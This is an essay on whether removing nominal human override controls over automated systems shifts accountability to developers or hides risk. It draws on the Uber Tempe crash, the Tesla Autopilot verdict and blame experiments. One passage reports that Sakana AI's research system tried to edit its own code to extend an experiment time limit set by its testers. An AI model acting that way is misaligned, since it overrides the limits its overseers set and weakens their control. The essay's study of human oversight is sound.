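# Whether removing human override controls concentrates accountability or only hides risk

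## The case for removing nominal overrides, and the terms it uses

Many automated systems have a person who can overrule them in principle but almost never does. In an ordinary case, an office manager signs off expense claims that software has already checked against the company's rules. She receives two hundred every Friday and approves them all, because the software is nearly always right and checking even one properly would take ten minutes. When a false claim goes through, the auditors find her signature on it, and nobody questions the firm that wrote the software or the executive who decided to rely on it.

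The same arrangement exists on roads, in cockpits, in welfare offices, on trading floors and lately among AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. The argument for removing the control is that the manager catches almost nothing, while her signature draws blame away from the people who could have prevented the error. The opposing argument is that removing her gives up a chance to correct mistakes and leaves the danger unmonitored. People on both sides use "oversight" and "responsibility" loosely, and defining these words resolves some of the disagreement.

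### Overrides, accountability and liability

An override is any means by which a person can block, change or stop what an automated system does. It is nominal when it exists on paper but the person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to use it well; "token oversight" means the same thing. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list what a person needs for oversight to be more than nominal: the power to change what the system does or what follows from it, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong and which action would help, control over their own attention and conduct, and the wish to reduce the risk. A stop button that doesn't work, which they call a "pseudo-option", gives the person no power over the system. The manager's button works, but she lacks the knowledge to use it well because she can't tell a false claim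 from a true one in the few seconds she has.

So whether an override is nominal depends on the conditions the reviewer works under. If the same manager had five claims and a free afternoon, her approval would be a real check. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly argues that a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

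Overrides also differ in timing. Under step approval, a person must approve each action beforehand, as the manager does. Live intervention happens while the system is acting, as when a driver brakes or a user interrupts a program. Stop control is the power to halt a system, or a whole fleet of them, and keep it halted until someone has repaired it. An organisation can drop one of these and keep the others. If the company abolishes the Friday approvals, its finance director can still switch the software off after a bad month, because she can make that decision from the month's figures without having to react quickly.

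Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The definition comes from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, and Grote, Parker and Crowston adopt it in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*. Bovens calls the party the actor and whoever it answers to the forum, which may be an employer, a regulator, a court or the public. In the expenses story, the manager is the actor and the auditors are her forum, while the software firm has no forum.

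Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm or be punished for it, is a narrow form of accountability. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses in which someone can be responsible for an event: they helped cause it, they had a task or duty connected with it, they are legally liable for it, or they are morally responsible for it. Someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. An engineer might explain her decisions to an inquiry and lose her job without having to pay damages. A manufacturer can also settle a lawsuit without explaining what happened. The paper assumes that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but can't bear legal or moral responsibility. Saying "the algorithm did it" therefore identifies a cause but not who is accountable. The candidates are the overseer, the developer (the party that builds the system) and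 the deployer (the party that puts it to use), though the last two are sometimes the same company.

### The argument for removal

Step by step, the case for removing a nominal override is this:

1. People oversee automation badly, above all automation that is usually right.
2. When the system fails, the nominal overseer attracts the blame.
3. Developers and deployers therefore take less care than they would if the blame fell on them.
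4. Without the overseer, the blame returns to them, and the care returns with it.

If all of that holds, the override does harm by being there, and it should go.

The best supported of these claims is that people oversee automation badly. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described process plants and flight decks whose designers considered the operator unreliable, automated everything they could and left the operator with the rest, which was largely monitoring. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skills also fade without use, yet operators have to take over when something has already gone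 wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies this point to current AI, because people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the work that the AI now does.

Automation bias, a related weakness, is the tendency to defer to an automated system and look less hard for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows the system's advice despite contrary evidence. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews the research on both. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Decisions don't necessarily improve when people do override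 the system. Judges in several American jurisdictions often depart from the advice of risk-assessment software, frequently to detain defendants whom the software recommended for release.

People who oversee a system badly can still catch some of its errors, though. Michigan's unemployment agency once let a system called MiDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, report that an audit later found 93% of those accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have been of a different sort, so human review may not explain the whole gap. A 44% error rate is still dreadful oversight, but on these figures it was much better than none. Sterz and colleagues, reviewing research across several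 fields, call the results on human oversight mixed.

The claim about blame comes mainly from the anthropologist Madeleine Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that the human operator of a complex automated system can instead protect the technology's reputation, by absorbing blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room didn't show the level of the remaining water directly, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* was blaming "human error" on its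 front page. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. She objects that the coverage blamed only them, when managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, and designers had built a misleading control room.

Elish writes about blame in the press and in public opinion and leaves legal liability aside. Crootof and colleagues extend the point to law, noting that American judges regularly assign liability for accidents involving robots to the human in the loop. Most writers on the subject cite the case of the safety driver in Uber's fatal test-car crash of 2018.

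Evidence that developers and deployers take less care as a result is thinner. The best example in Crootof and colleagues is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had a new, error-prone navigation system. Its captain had put the system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. The notice showing which station had control was in such small type that neither helmsman registered it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to fitting a modified version of the same system across its destroyers. As the buyer, the Navy seems very much to have escaped blame. But after surveying its crews, it later decided to replace the touchscreens with physical wheels and throttles, so it did learn something,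 though not through being blamed.

Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the police officers who used it, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Neither case measures care directly, but a theory of incentives connects both to the argument. Grote and colleagues set it out most clearly, arguing that control enables people to prevent bad outcomes and accountability motivates them to do so. They name two mismatches, accountability without control and control without accountability. The two are linked when the party in control passes its accountability to a party without control, such as a nominal overseer. Grote and colleagues offer this theory as a set of propositions for others to test.

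The weakest claim is that blame and care return to the developer once the overseer has gone. Elish discusses one series of accidents in which something like this happened. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. The press wrote of a "computer mistake" and the lawsuits were brought against the manufacturer. Elish offers two explanations. The first is that the technicians plainly could not have known about the fault, which supports the argument, since a visibly powerless operator escapes blame. The second, which has nothing to do with whether an overseer was present, is that the facts came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer.

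The blame did not fall on anyone in particular, either. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum used the same accidents to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which so many programmers and executives contribute to a failure that no individual's responsibility stands out. Blame can also shift to other people involved. Elish observes that press coverage attributed nearly all the collisions of Google's test cars between 2015 and 2017 to other drivers, although a surprising number were rear-end collisions and the cars' unusual caution may have misled the drivers behind them.

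Whether liability reaches the developer also depends on the law. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article by the law professor Charlotte Tschider, is the nearest thing to a legal version of the argument, since it proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Under present law, liability often fails to reach people outside the loop because contracts limit what AI companies owe and victims struggle to show where a fault began. Removing the overseer would change neither. A legislature would have to act, and it could move the liability without removing the overseer. The argument for removal wrongly assumes that blame and control must go together. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) recommends a similar legal change, with responsibility assigned according to what each arrangement lets the human do, to avoid "scapegoating".

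### The reply

Those who want to keep an override can put their case just as briefly:

1. Errors will occur that no designer foresaw.
2. Someone must be able to correct them.
3. Blame after the event does not undo the harm.

On this view the means of correction should stay, whoever ends up paying.

Few people dispute that unforeseen errors will occur. Elish, who does not oppose automation itself, points out that no one can program a system for every event, and that most accidents involve a combination of circumstances nobody anticipated. Bainbridge noticed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Passi and Singh give a recent example. The company Sakana AI built a system to do scientific research unaided, and its testers limited how long an experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to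 edit the code to extend the limit. Its makers found out because they were testing the system and could see what it had done.

It is much less obvious that a person can correct such errors. In a 2026 essay on military AI for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, asks why one operator under extreme time pressure would do better in a situation too new for a system trained on extensive data. This is a strong point against last-second intervention, but it is much weaker when the person has an hour, can ask colleagues, or only needs to recognise that results have been going wrong for a week.

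Bainbridge had already argued that the choice between human and automatic control should depend on how much time there is to respond. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. A person can handle the shutdown if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft in flight is a harder case because it can't simply be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

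Blame does come too late for harm already done. A court can order compensation for lost wages, but it can't bring back a pedestrian who was killed. The prospect of blame may still prevent the next accident by giving a developer reason to search harder for faults before release. But some faults appear only in use, and then it matters how soon somebody notices and whether that person can do anything.

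The reply doesn't justify keeping the office manager's override as it is. A nominal override is by definition one that its holder can't use well, so the need for correction is a reason to repair it, by sending her fewer claims and more information, or to give the power to someone better placed to use it. An advocate of removal could accept a repair too. The two sides disagree mainly about cases where repair is impossible or costs more than anyone will pay, and Green, for one, doubts that training or better design will make human oversight reliable in most government settings.

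Correcting errors is also only one reason to keep a person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues count nine roles. A person may correct the system's mistakes, which includes adjusting its advice to an unusual case, such as a patient who refuses blood transfusions. A person may also act as a backstop in an emergency, or slow the process down, as requiring human approval for each trade would slow high-speed trading. Some roles serve the people affected by the system, by giving reasons for a decision, respecting their dignity, or connecting them with the system. The remaining roles are to protect jobs, to signal that regulators have responded to a worry, and to carry the responsibility, which is fair if the person has real power over the outcome but otherwise a kind of sacrifice.

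A record of never rejecting anything shows only that a person isn't correcting errors. She may still be slowing the process usefully, or be the only one who can explain a refusal to the employee it affects. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there only for show. The case for removal is strong for those people, but weak for someone whose job is to shut the system down once in ten years and who will also have rejected nothing until then.

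### How far the critics go

The argument takes its premises from writers who do not go as far as its conclusion, and none of them calls for removing every control. Passi and Singh hold that AI agents will always need human oversight, and want developers and deployers to share the work of making it possible. *The Human Oversight Fallacy*, a position paper on European law, warns that oversight as lawmakers now conceive it may be an "illusion of control", but still calls it a necessary safeguard. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide; they want regulators to be clear about what role the person is meant to serve. Elish wants certification to change. She explains that regulators certify an autopilot as software, which counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so a failure in the handover can only be blamed on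 the pilot. She wants regulators to assess how the human and the machine work together, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall.

Green's criticism is the most sweeping. He examined 41 policy documents on government algorithms, of which 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input, and he found little evidence that people can do what any of them require. Yet he rejects simply abandoning human oversight and relying on the algorithm. Under his alternative, institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it proposes works, and the public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the system. If officials trust an algorithm only on condition that someone keeps overriding it, he thinks they should improve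 it or stop using it, so he would often remove the algorithm where an override is nominal.

Grote and colleagues propose that accountability should follow control. Users are accountable for the outcome as long as they can understand and correct the system. Once it is too complex for users, accountability passes to the developers, who should restrict the system to conditions they can vouch for. For example, they could limit a face recognition system to well-lit photographs if it was trained only on those. When even the developers can't predict what the system will do, senior management is accountable. Someone keeps a form of control at each stage, even if they can only set limits and monitor the results. This is an argument against nominal oversight, since overseers would no longer be accountable for what they can't affect, but it doesn't imply that the system should run unmonitored.

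Santoro wants to remove last-second overrides of single targeting decisions. His example is a report that links a threat to a white van, in a place where most white vans are harmless. Somebody must decide how many missed threats and how many civilian deaths are tolerable, and he argues that commanders should decide this in advance and build it into the system, because an operator under fire will decide it differently each time. He would keep operators who watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the pattern of engagements, and who step in when they see one. Engineers, procurement officers and commanders would each answer for their own part, under the distinctions military law already draws between mistake, negligence and intent.

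The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes furthest. In his talk *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), he argued that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so ignore the AI's advice when following it would help most. On his view, people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to defer to the AI, as Odysseus had himself bound to the mast, and others may impose that commitment if they refuse. This argument supports removing an override even from a competent person who is paying attention, so it is bolder than the case against nominal overrides. But Himmelreich limits it to "some situations", and it covers only a person's choice to accept or reject advice in a single case. It also depends on the AI being the better judge of the hard cases. If the system itself breaks down, a person's poor sense of which cases are hard is no reason to stop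 anyone from switching it off.

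## Who was blamed when a driver was kept as overseer

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over if the software failed. She is the only person prosecutors charged over the death. Her case fits the idea of the moral crumple zone well in that the operator took the punishment, but less well in that the idea also assumes the operator had little power to prevent what happened.

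### The crash in Tempe

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with radar, cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an automated driving system still under development. It could drive itself only on routes Uber had already mapped. That night it was on its second lap of an 11-mile loop, travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. There was no crosswalk where Herzberg was crossing.

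The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and had ample room to stop, but it then failed to classify her consistently.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path, or action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
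| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; system begins a gentle slowdown |
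| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a new object with no history of movement. The software also based its predictions of movement on the classification. It predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane, but it had no equivalent prediction for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian anyway. Uber knew that people crossed on foot there and elsewhere, and it relied on its operators to handle this hazard. Its training course taught them to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the investigators that they encountered them routinely.

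Uber had done the same with emergency braking. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), the software waited one second while it rechecked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed gently and sounded an alert, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came a fifth of a second before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

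The Volvo came from the factory with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever the test software was driving, because Uber's radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber looked for a solution and within nine months had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which command should have priority, and kept the factory system on.

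An inward-facing camera recorded that Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her streaming account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. Her lawyers disputed part of this, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). They said that the programme was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat, and that she was reading a messaging app used by Uber's staff on a work phone. She was not watching the road in either version, but in theirs her employer's messages had distracted her.

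By the usual tests of time, information, skill and authority, Vasquez had a real ability to intervene. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Vasquez had a clear view, at least three weeks' training and a working brake pedal. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the software had announced that it was disengaging, and she had taken control within three seconds. But she lacked attention, which Sterz and colleagues also count as a condition for effective oversight, and Uber had made it much harder than necessary for her to stay attentive.

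Vasquez had been around the same loop 73 times with the software driving. Uber had originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log the system's behaviour, but about five months before the crash it gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. Managers could have used the inward-facing cameras to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely looked, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones, and fired half of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. It also pointed to research showing that people miss a larger share of a system's failures when failures are rarer.

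The driver could have intervened in time in any particular six seconds, but a system that relied on this was likely to fail sooner or later. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe and needed all of them to be looking up at the right moment, though most of their shifts must have been uneventful. While a criminal court examines the six seconds, an engineer deciding whether to rely on a human as the main protection in an emergency ought to consider all the shifts. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that the company had grown complacent in the same way as its driver, deciding it could do without the second person because the tests were going well.

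### Who answered for Herzberg's death

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs. Visual Expert, a human factors website, objects that this conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The objection has some force, because the NTSB itself called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which an employer can plan for.

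Researchers who study accidents tend to distrust the search for one main cause. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents arise from how the parts of a system interact, including its managers and their incentives, and that attributing an accident to operator error oversimplifies it. The NTSB's long list of contributing factors is closer to this view than its one-sentence conclusion is. But the agency does not assign fault, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

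Prosecutors decided on Uber's criminal liability more than eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, which included findings on the brakes and the missing second operator. The crash happened in Maricopa County, but the county attorney's office there had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk. In a one-page letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. With Uber out of the case, Maricopa no longer had a conflict of interest, so Polk sent the file back for a decision on Vasquez. She recommended that an expert analyse the video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

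Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Superior Court of Arizona's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years and made her liable for the victims' economic losses. It did not yet settle whether the offence would be a felony or a misdemeanour. One of her lawyers told the judge that Uber shared the blame, because a crash was only a matter of time once it put her in the car alone. The prosecutor answered that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

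Both were right. Vasquez broke a rule she knew, and someone died as a result. In a chapter on military AI, Devitt writes that operators deserve moral blame only if they know the situation, are able to intervene and are free to decide. Ignorance is an excuse unless their own actions kept them uninformed. A driver who watches television instead of the road falls under that exception. That doesn't mean Vasquez deserved all the blame, but in criminal law she received all of it.

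Uber also faced some consequences. It reached a settlement with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, as 12News reported. Uber stopped all its tests on public roads the day after the crash, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend its permission to test there. Both suspensions were uses of stop control, and they worked without anyone having to react within seconds. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, it had put the second person back in the car and installed cameras that raised an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalkers, and braked immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a version of this software started braking more than four seconds before the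 original moment of impact, and the car did not hit Herzberg.

This record bears on the claim that developers take less care when an overseer will absorb the blame. Uber certainly took less care because Vasquez was there. According to the NTSB, it relied on the operator as the primary protection in an emergency, and the software's braking was in some respects weaker than the Volvo brake it had replaced. But Uber could have done this simply because it expected her to brake, even if nobody there expected her to take the blame. The two explanations point to different remedies. If Uber took less care because the driver would be blamed, moving the liability to Uber would help even with the driver still in place. If Uber trusted the driver too much, somebody has to tell the engineers that the driver won't reliably brake, and the threat of a lawsuit is only one way to get them to listen.

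Uber also made its repairs before prosecutors had decided whether to charge either the company or Vasquez. It had to respond to a death, a suspended programme, a settlement, a federal investigation and a possible prosecution, and there is no way to tell which mattered most. The investigation did make Uber account for its conduct. The company handed over its data, explained its design choices and received a public judgement on them. That is accountability in the full sense, though the NTSB can only recommend changes, and the consequences came from elsewhere.

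Removing Vasquez from the car without changing anything else would not have saved anyone. It would have left no obvious defendant, but whether Arizona would then have prosecuted Uber is guesswork, because Polk gave no reasons for clearing the company.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida crash a year later had a different legal outcome. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek reports that the car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. The legal publisher Quimbee puts the speed at 65 mph in its case summary and says Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

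Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the person in the driver's seat remains responsible for watching the road. It is not an automated driving system in the sense that Uber's was, so McGee was more plainly the driver than Vasquez had been. He chose to use the system in his own car, and he too took his eyes off the road because of a phone. If keeping a human in control reliably shielded the company, it should have done so here.

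In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67% responsible. The jury set compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the wrongdoer, on Tesla alone. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) puts Tesla's total at about $243 million.

The jury held the driver, McGee, mainly at fault and still ordered the company to pay a very large sum for its own conduct. It did so without anyone first taking away McGee's control of the brakes, whereas people who argue for removal tend to assume that only one party can hold blame, so that it must be taken off the overseer before it can reach the developer. Ideas about who was to blame for crashes in ordinary cars went through a similar change long ago. Kroll and colleagues recall that when Ralph Nader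 published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, the car industry saw crashes as isolated events caused by reckless drivers. Without proposing that people stop driving, Nader argued that responsibility ran through the whole of society, including carmakers.

McGee's presence did save Tesla money, however. His share of the compensatory damages is about $86 million, which Tesla would presumably have owed if there had been no driver to share the fault. His presence may yet save Tesla much more. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there. Tesla's supporters filed their briefs on 9 July 2026. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation,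 a conservative public-interest law firm, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

This argument is very nearly a legal version of the crumple zone, because it uses the driver's fault as a reason not to punish the manufacturer. It seems logically weak, since the driver's larger share of the blame for a death doesn't show how badly the manufacturer behaved. But if the judges accept it and leave the rest of the verdict alone, Tesla will owe about $43 million instead of about $243 million.

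Other briefs challenge the verdict on grounds less related to McGee. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies say the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, a cap they say Florida law requires. Based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the cap would leave about $129 million in punitive damages.

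The Miami verdict is also only one verdict, and Tesla has usually avoided another. In September 2026 the company settled a case over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine standing across the road at about 70 mph. The driver died and his brother was seriously injured. IT之家 (2026), another Chinese technology site, reports that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation to proceed. It says Tesla tends to settle such cases quietly just before they reach a jury, and has settled faster since the Miami verdict. The terms of the California settlement are confidential. Such a settlement makes the company pay something but doesn't make it explain its design in public, so it provides liability with very little accountability.

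Uber and Tesla fared differently mainly because they faced different kinds of proceeding. In Arizona a prosecutor decided not to charge Uber, which settled civil claims with the family. In Florida the decision to pursue Tesla belonged to the injured people and their lawyers, who could ask a jury to apportion fault by percentage, which isn't possible in a criminal trial. Prosecutors have also charged a driver who was using Tesla's software. In 2022 a man in California faced vehicular manslaughter charges after his car ran a red light on Autopilot and killed two people, apparently the first felony case of its kind, according to NHPR. So in these cases prosecutors charged the person at the wheel, while the companies faced claims for money.

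### Experiments on where the blame goes

Real cases can't show what a jury would have decided if the same crash had involved a different overseer. In experiments, researchers can change one factor at a time, but participants know that nobody has died and that their answers have no consequences.

The best-known work on cars is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020). It described hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers, each a human or a machine, killed a pedestrian. One driver had primary control and the other could step in. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Tempe fits this second pattern, since the software failed to brake and the human failed to take over.

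Awad and colleagues concluded that the public is likely to underreact to faults in shared-control cars. They warned against letting jury verdicts set the safety standards for these cars, and suggested national laws instead. The Miami verdict partly supports their conclusion, since the jury put two-thirds of the fault on the driver. But the jury also punished Tesla with $200 million in damages, which was not an underreaction. Jurors in a real trial hear weeks of evidence about how a company designed and advertised its product, and that may matter more than the first impression a short description gives.

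Doctors who work with AI present a related problem. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer on a scan. In some versions, the radiologist had no AI. In others, an AI had also missed the abnormality, or had spotted it and the radiologist had disagreed. When the AI had spotted a brain bleed, 73% found the radiologist liable, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. For cancer, the figures were 79% and 64%.

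The comparison with the radiologist who worked alone is more useful for judging whether blame shifts. Without any AI, 56% of participants found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed and 65% for the missed cancer. Those figures were only slightly higher than when the AI had made the same mistake, and the differences were not statistically significant. Sharing the error with an AI therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection, while overruling an AI that was right increased the blame. However, participants judged only the radiologist, so the study doesn't show whether they would also have wanted the AI's maker to pay. Radiologists with time to study a scan also have real power to overrule the software, which the overseers at the centre of this dispute lack.

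Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested something much closer to a nominal override. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and an alarm signalled that the human should take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Depending on their assigned group, participants could choose among six, four, two or one of these, and an AI had greyed out the rest because it considered them unsafe. They had up to seven seconds to select an action or reject them all. The AI left the correct action available in every round but the last, when every action led to a crash. The researchers did this so that everyone would experience at least one failure before answering questions about responsibility on scales from one to seven.

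People with a single available action felt markedly less responsible than those with two, four or six (the overall effect was H = 98.87, p < .001, on a test that compares the groups' ranked answers). They also felt that they had done less to cause the outcome and knew less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. A choice between two options was apparently enough to make people feel that the decision was theirs. In principle, the one-action group could also choose to refuse, but refusing could not rescue the drone, and across the experiment people rejected everything in fewer than 2% of decisions.

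When the overseers felt less responsible, they did not hold the developer more responsible. Their ratings of the developer, the party that could answer for a bad design, did not differ significantly between the groups. Faas and colleagues summarise the ratings of the AI in the same way, but this slightly oversimplifies their results. Their analysis found a significant overall effect for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01) and a difference between the groups with one and six actions.

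The ratings don't show that responsibility disappeared, because participants rated each party on a separate scale and did not have to add to one what they subtracted from another. They may have considered the developer equally responsible in every version because the developer had done the same thing each time. Faas and colleagues also did not ask about the company that operated the drone, though people might well think of that company first when a machine makes the whole decision.

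More importantly, these findings describe how people felt about their own part in a simulated crash, and courts don't decide cases on such feelings. Awad's participants and the mock jurors judged somebody else, which is closer to what a jury does, but they weren't applying the law to evidence either. An overseer can feel almost no responsibility and still face charges because she signed the form or held the wheel. Overseers can also feel very responsible for decisions they barely controlled. Devitt expects society to punish the operators of military AI after civilian deaths while those who build and deploy the systems face little accountability, and warns that the operators may either become detached from their role or suffer lasting moral injury.

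In the drone study, limiting the overseer to one approved action made decisions faster and more accurate, while limiting the choice to four or two actions brought no significant improvement over six. The human therefore contributed least and felt least responsible in the only version that made the drone safer. Faas and colleagues ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer in that case. If the employer keeps one anyway, the overseer may do little except approve the AI's choice, and a court could still treat that approval as his decision. Removing him would end that unfairness, but on this evidence it would not make a developer answerable who wasn't already. None of these experiments tested full removal, since every version kept a human involved, and a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat comes closer to that case.

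## The Cruise robotaxi crash of October 2023

In September 2021 Cruise, which was about 79% owned by General Motors, began running taxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. Two years later one of them ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Unlike Uber's crash in Tempe, this one left no driver to prosecute. If the argument for removing human override controls is right, responsibility should have gone straight to the company, and knowing this should have made it careful. Cruise was held responsible, but there is little sign that expecting this had made it careful enough.

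### The crash and the second movement

Much of what the public knows about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. Cruise (2024) published a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators and a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, then merged their timelines and drew his own conclusions in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

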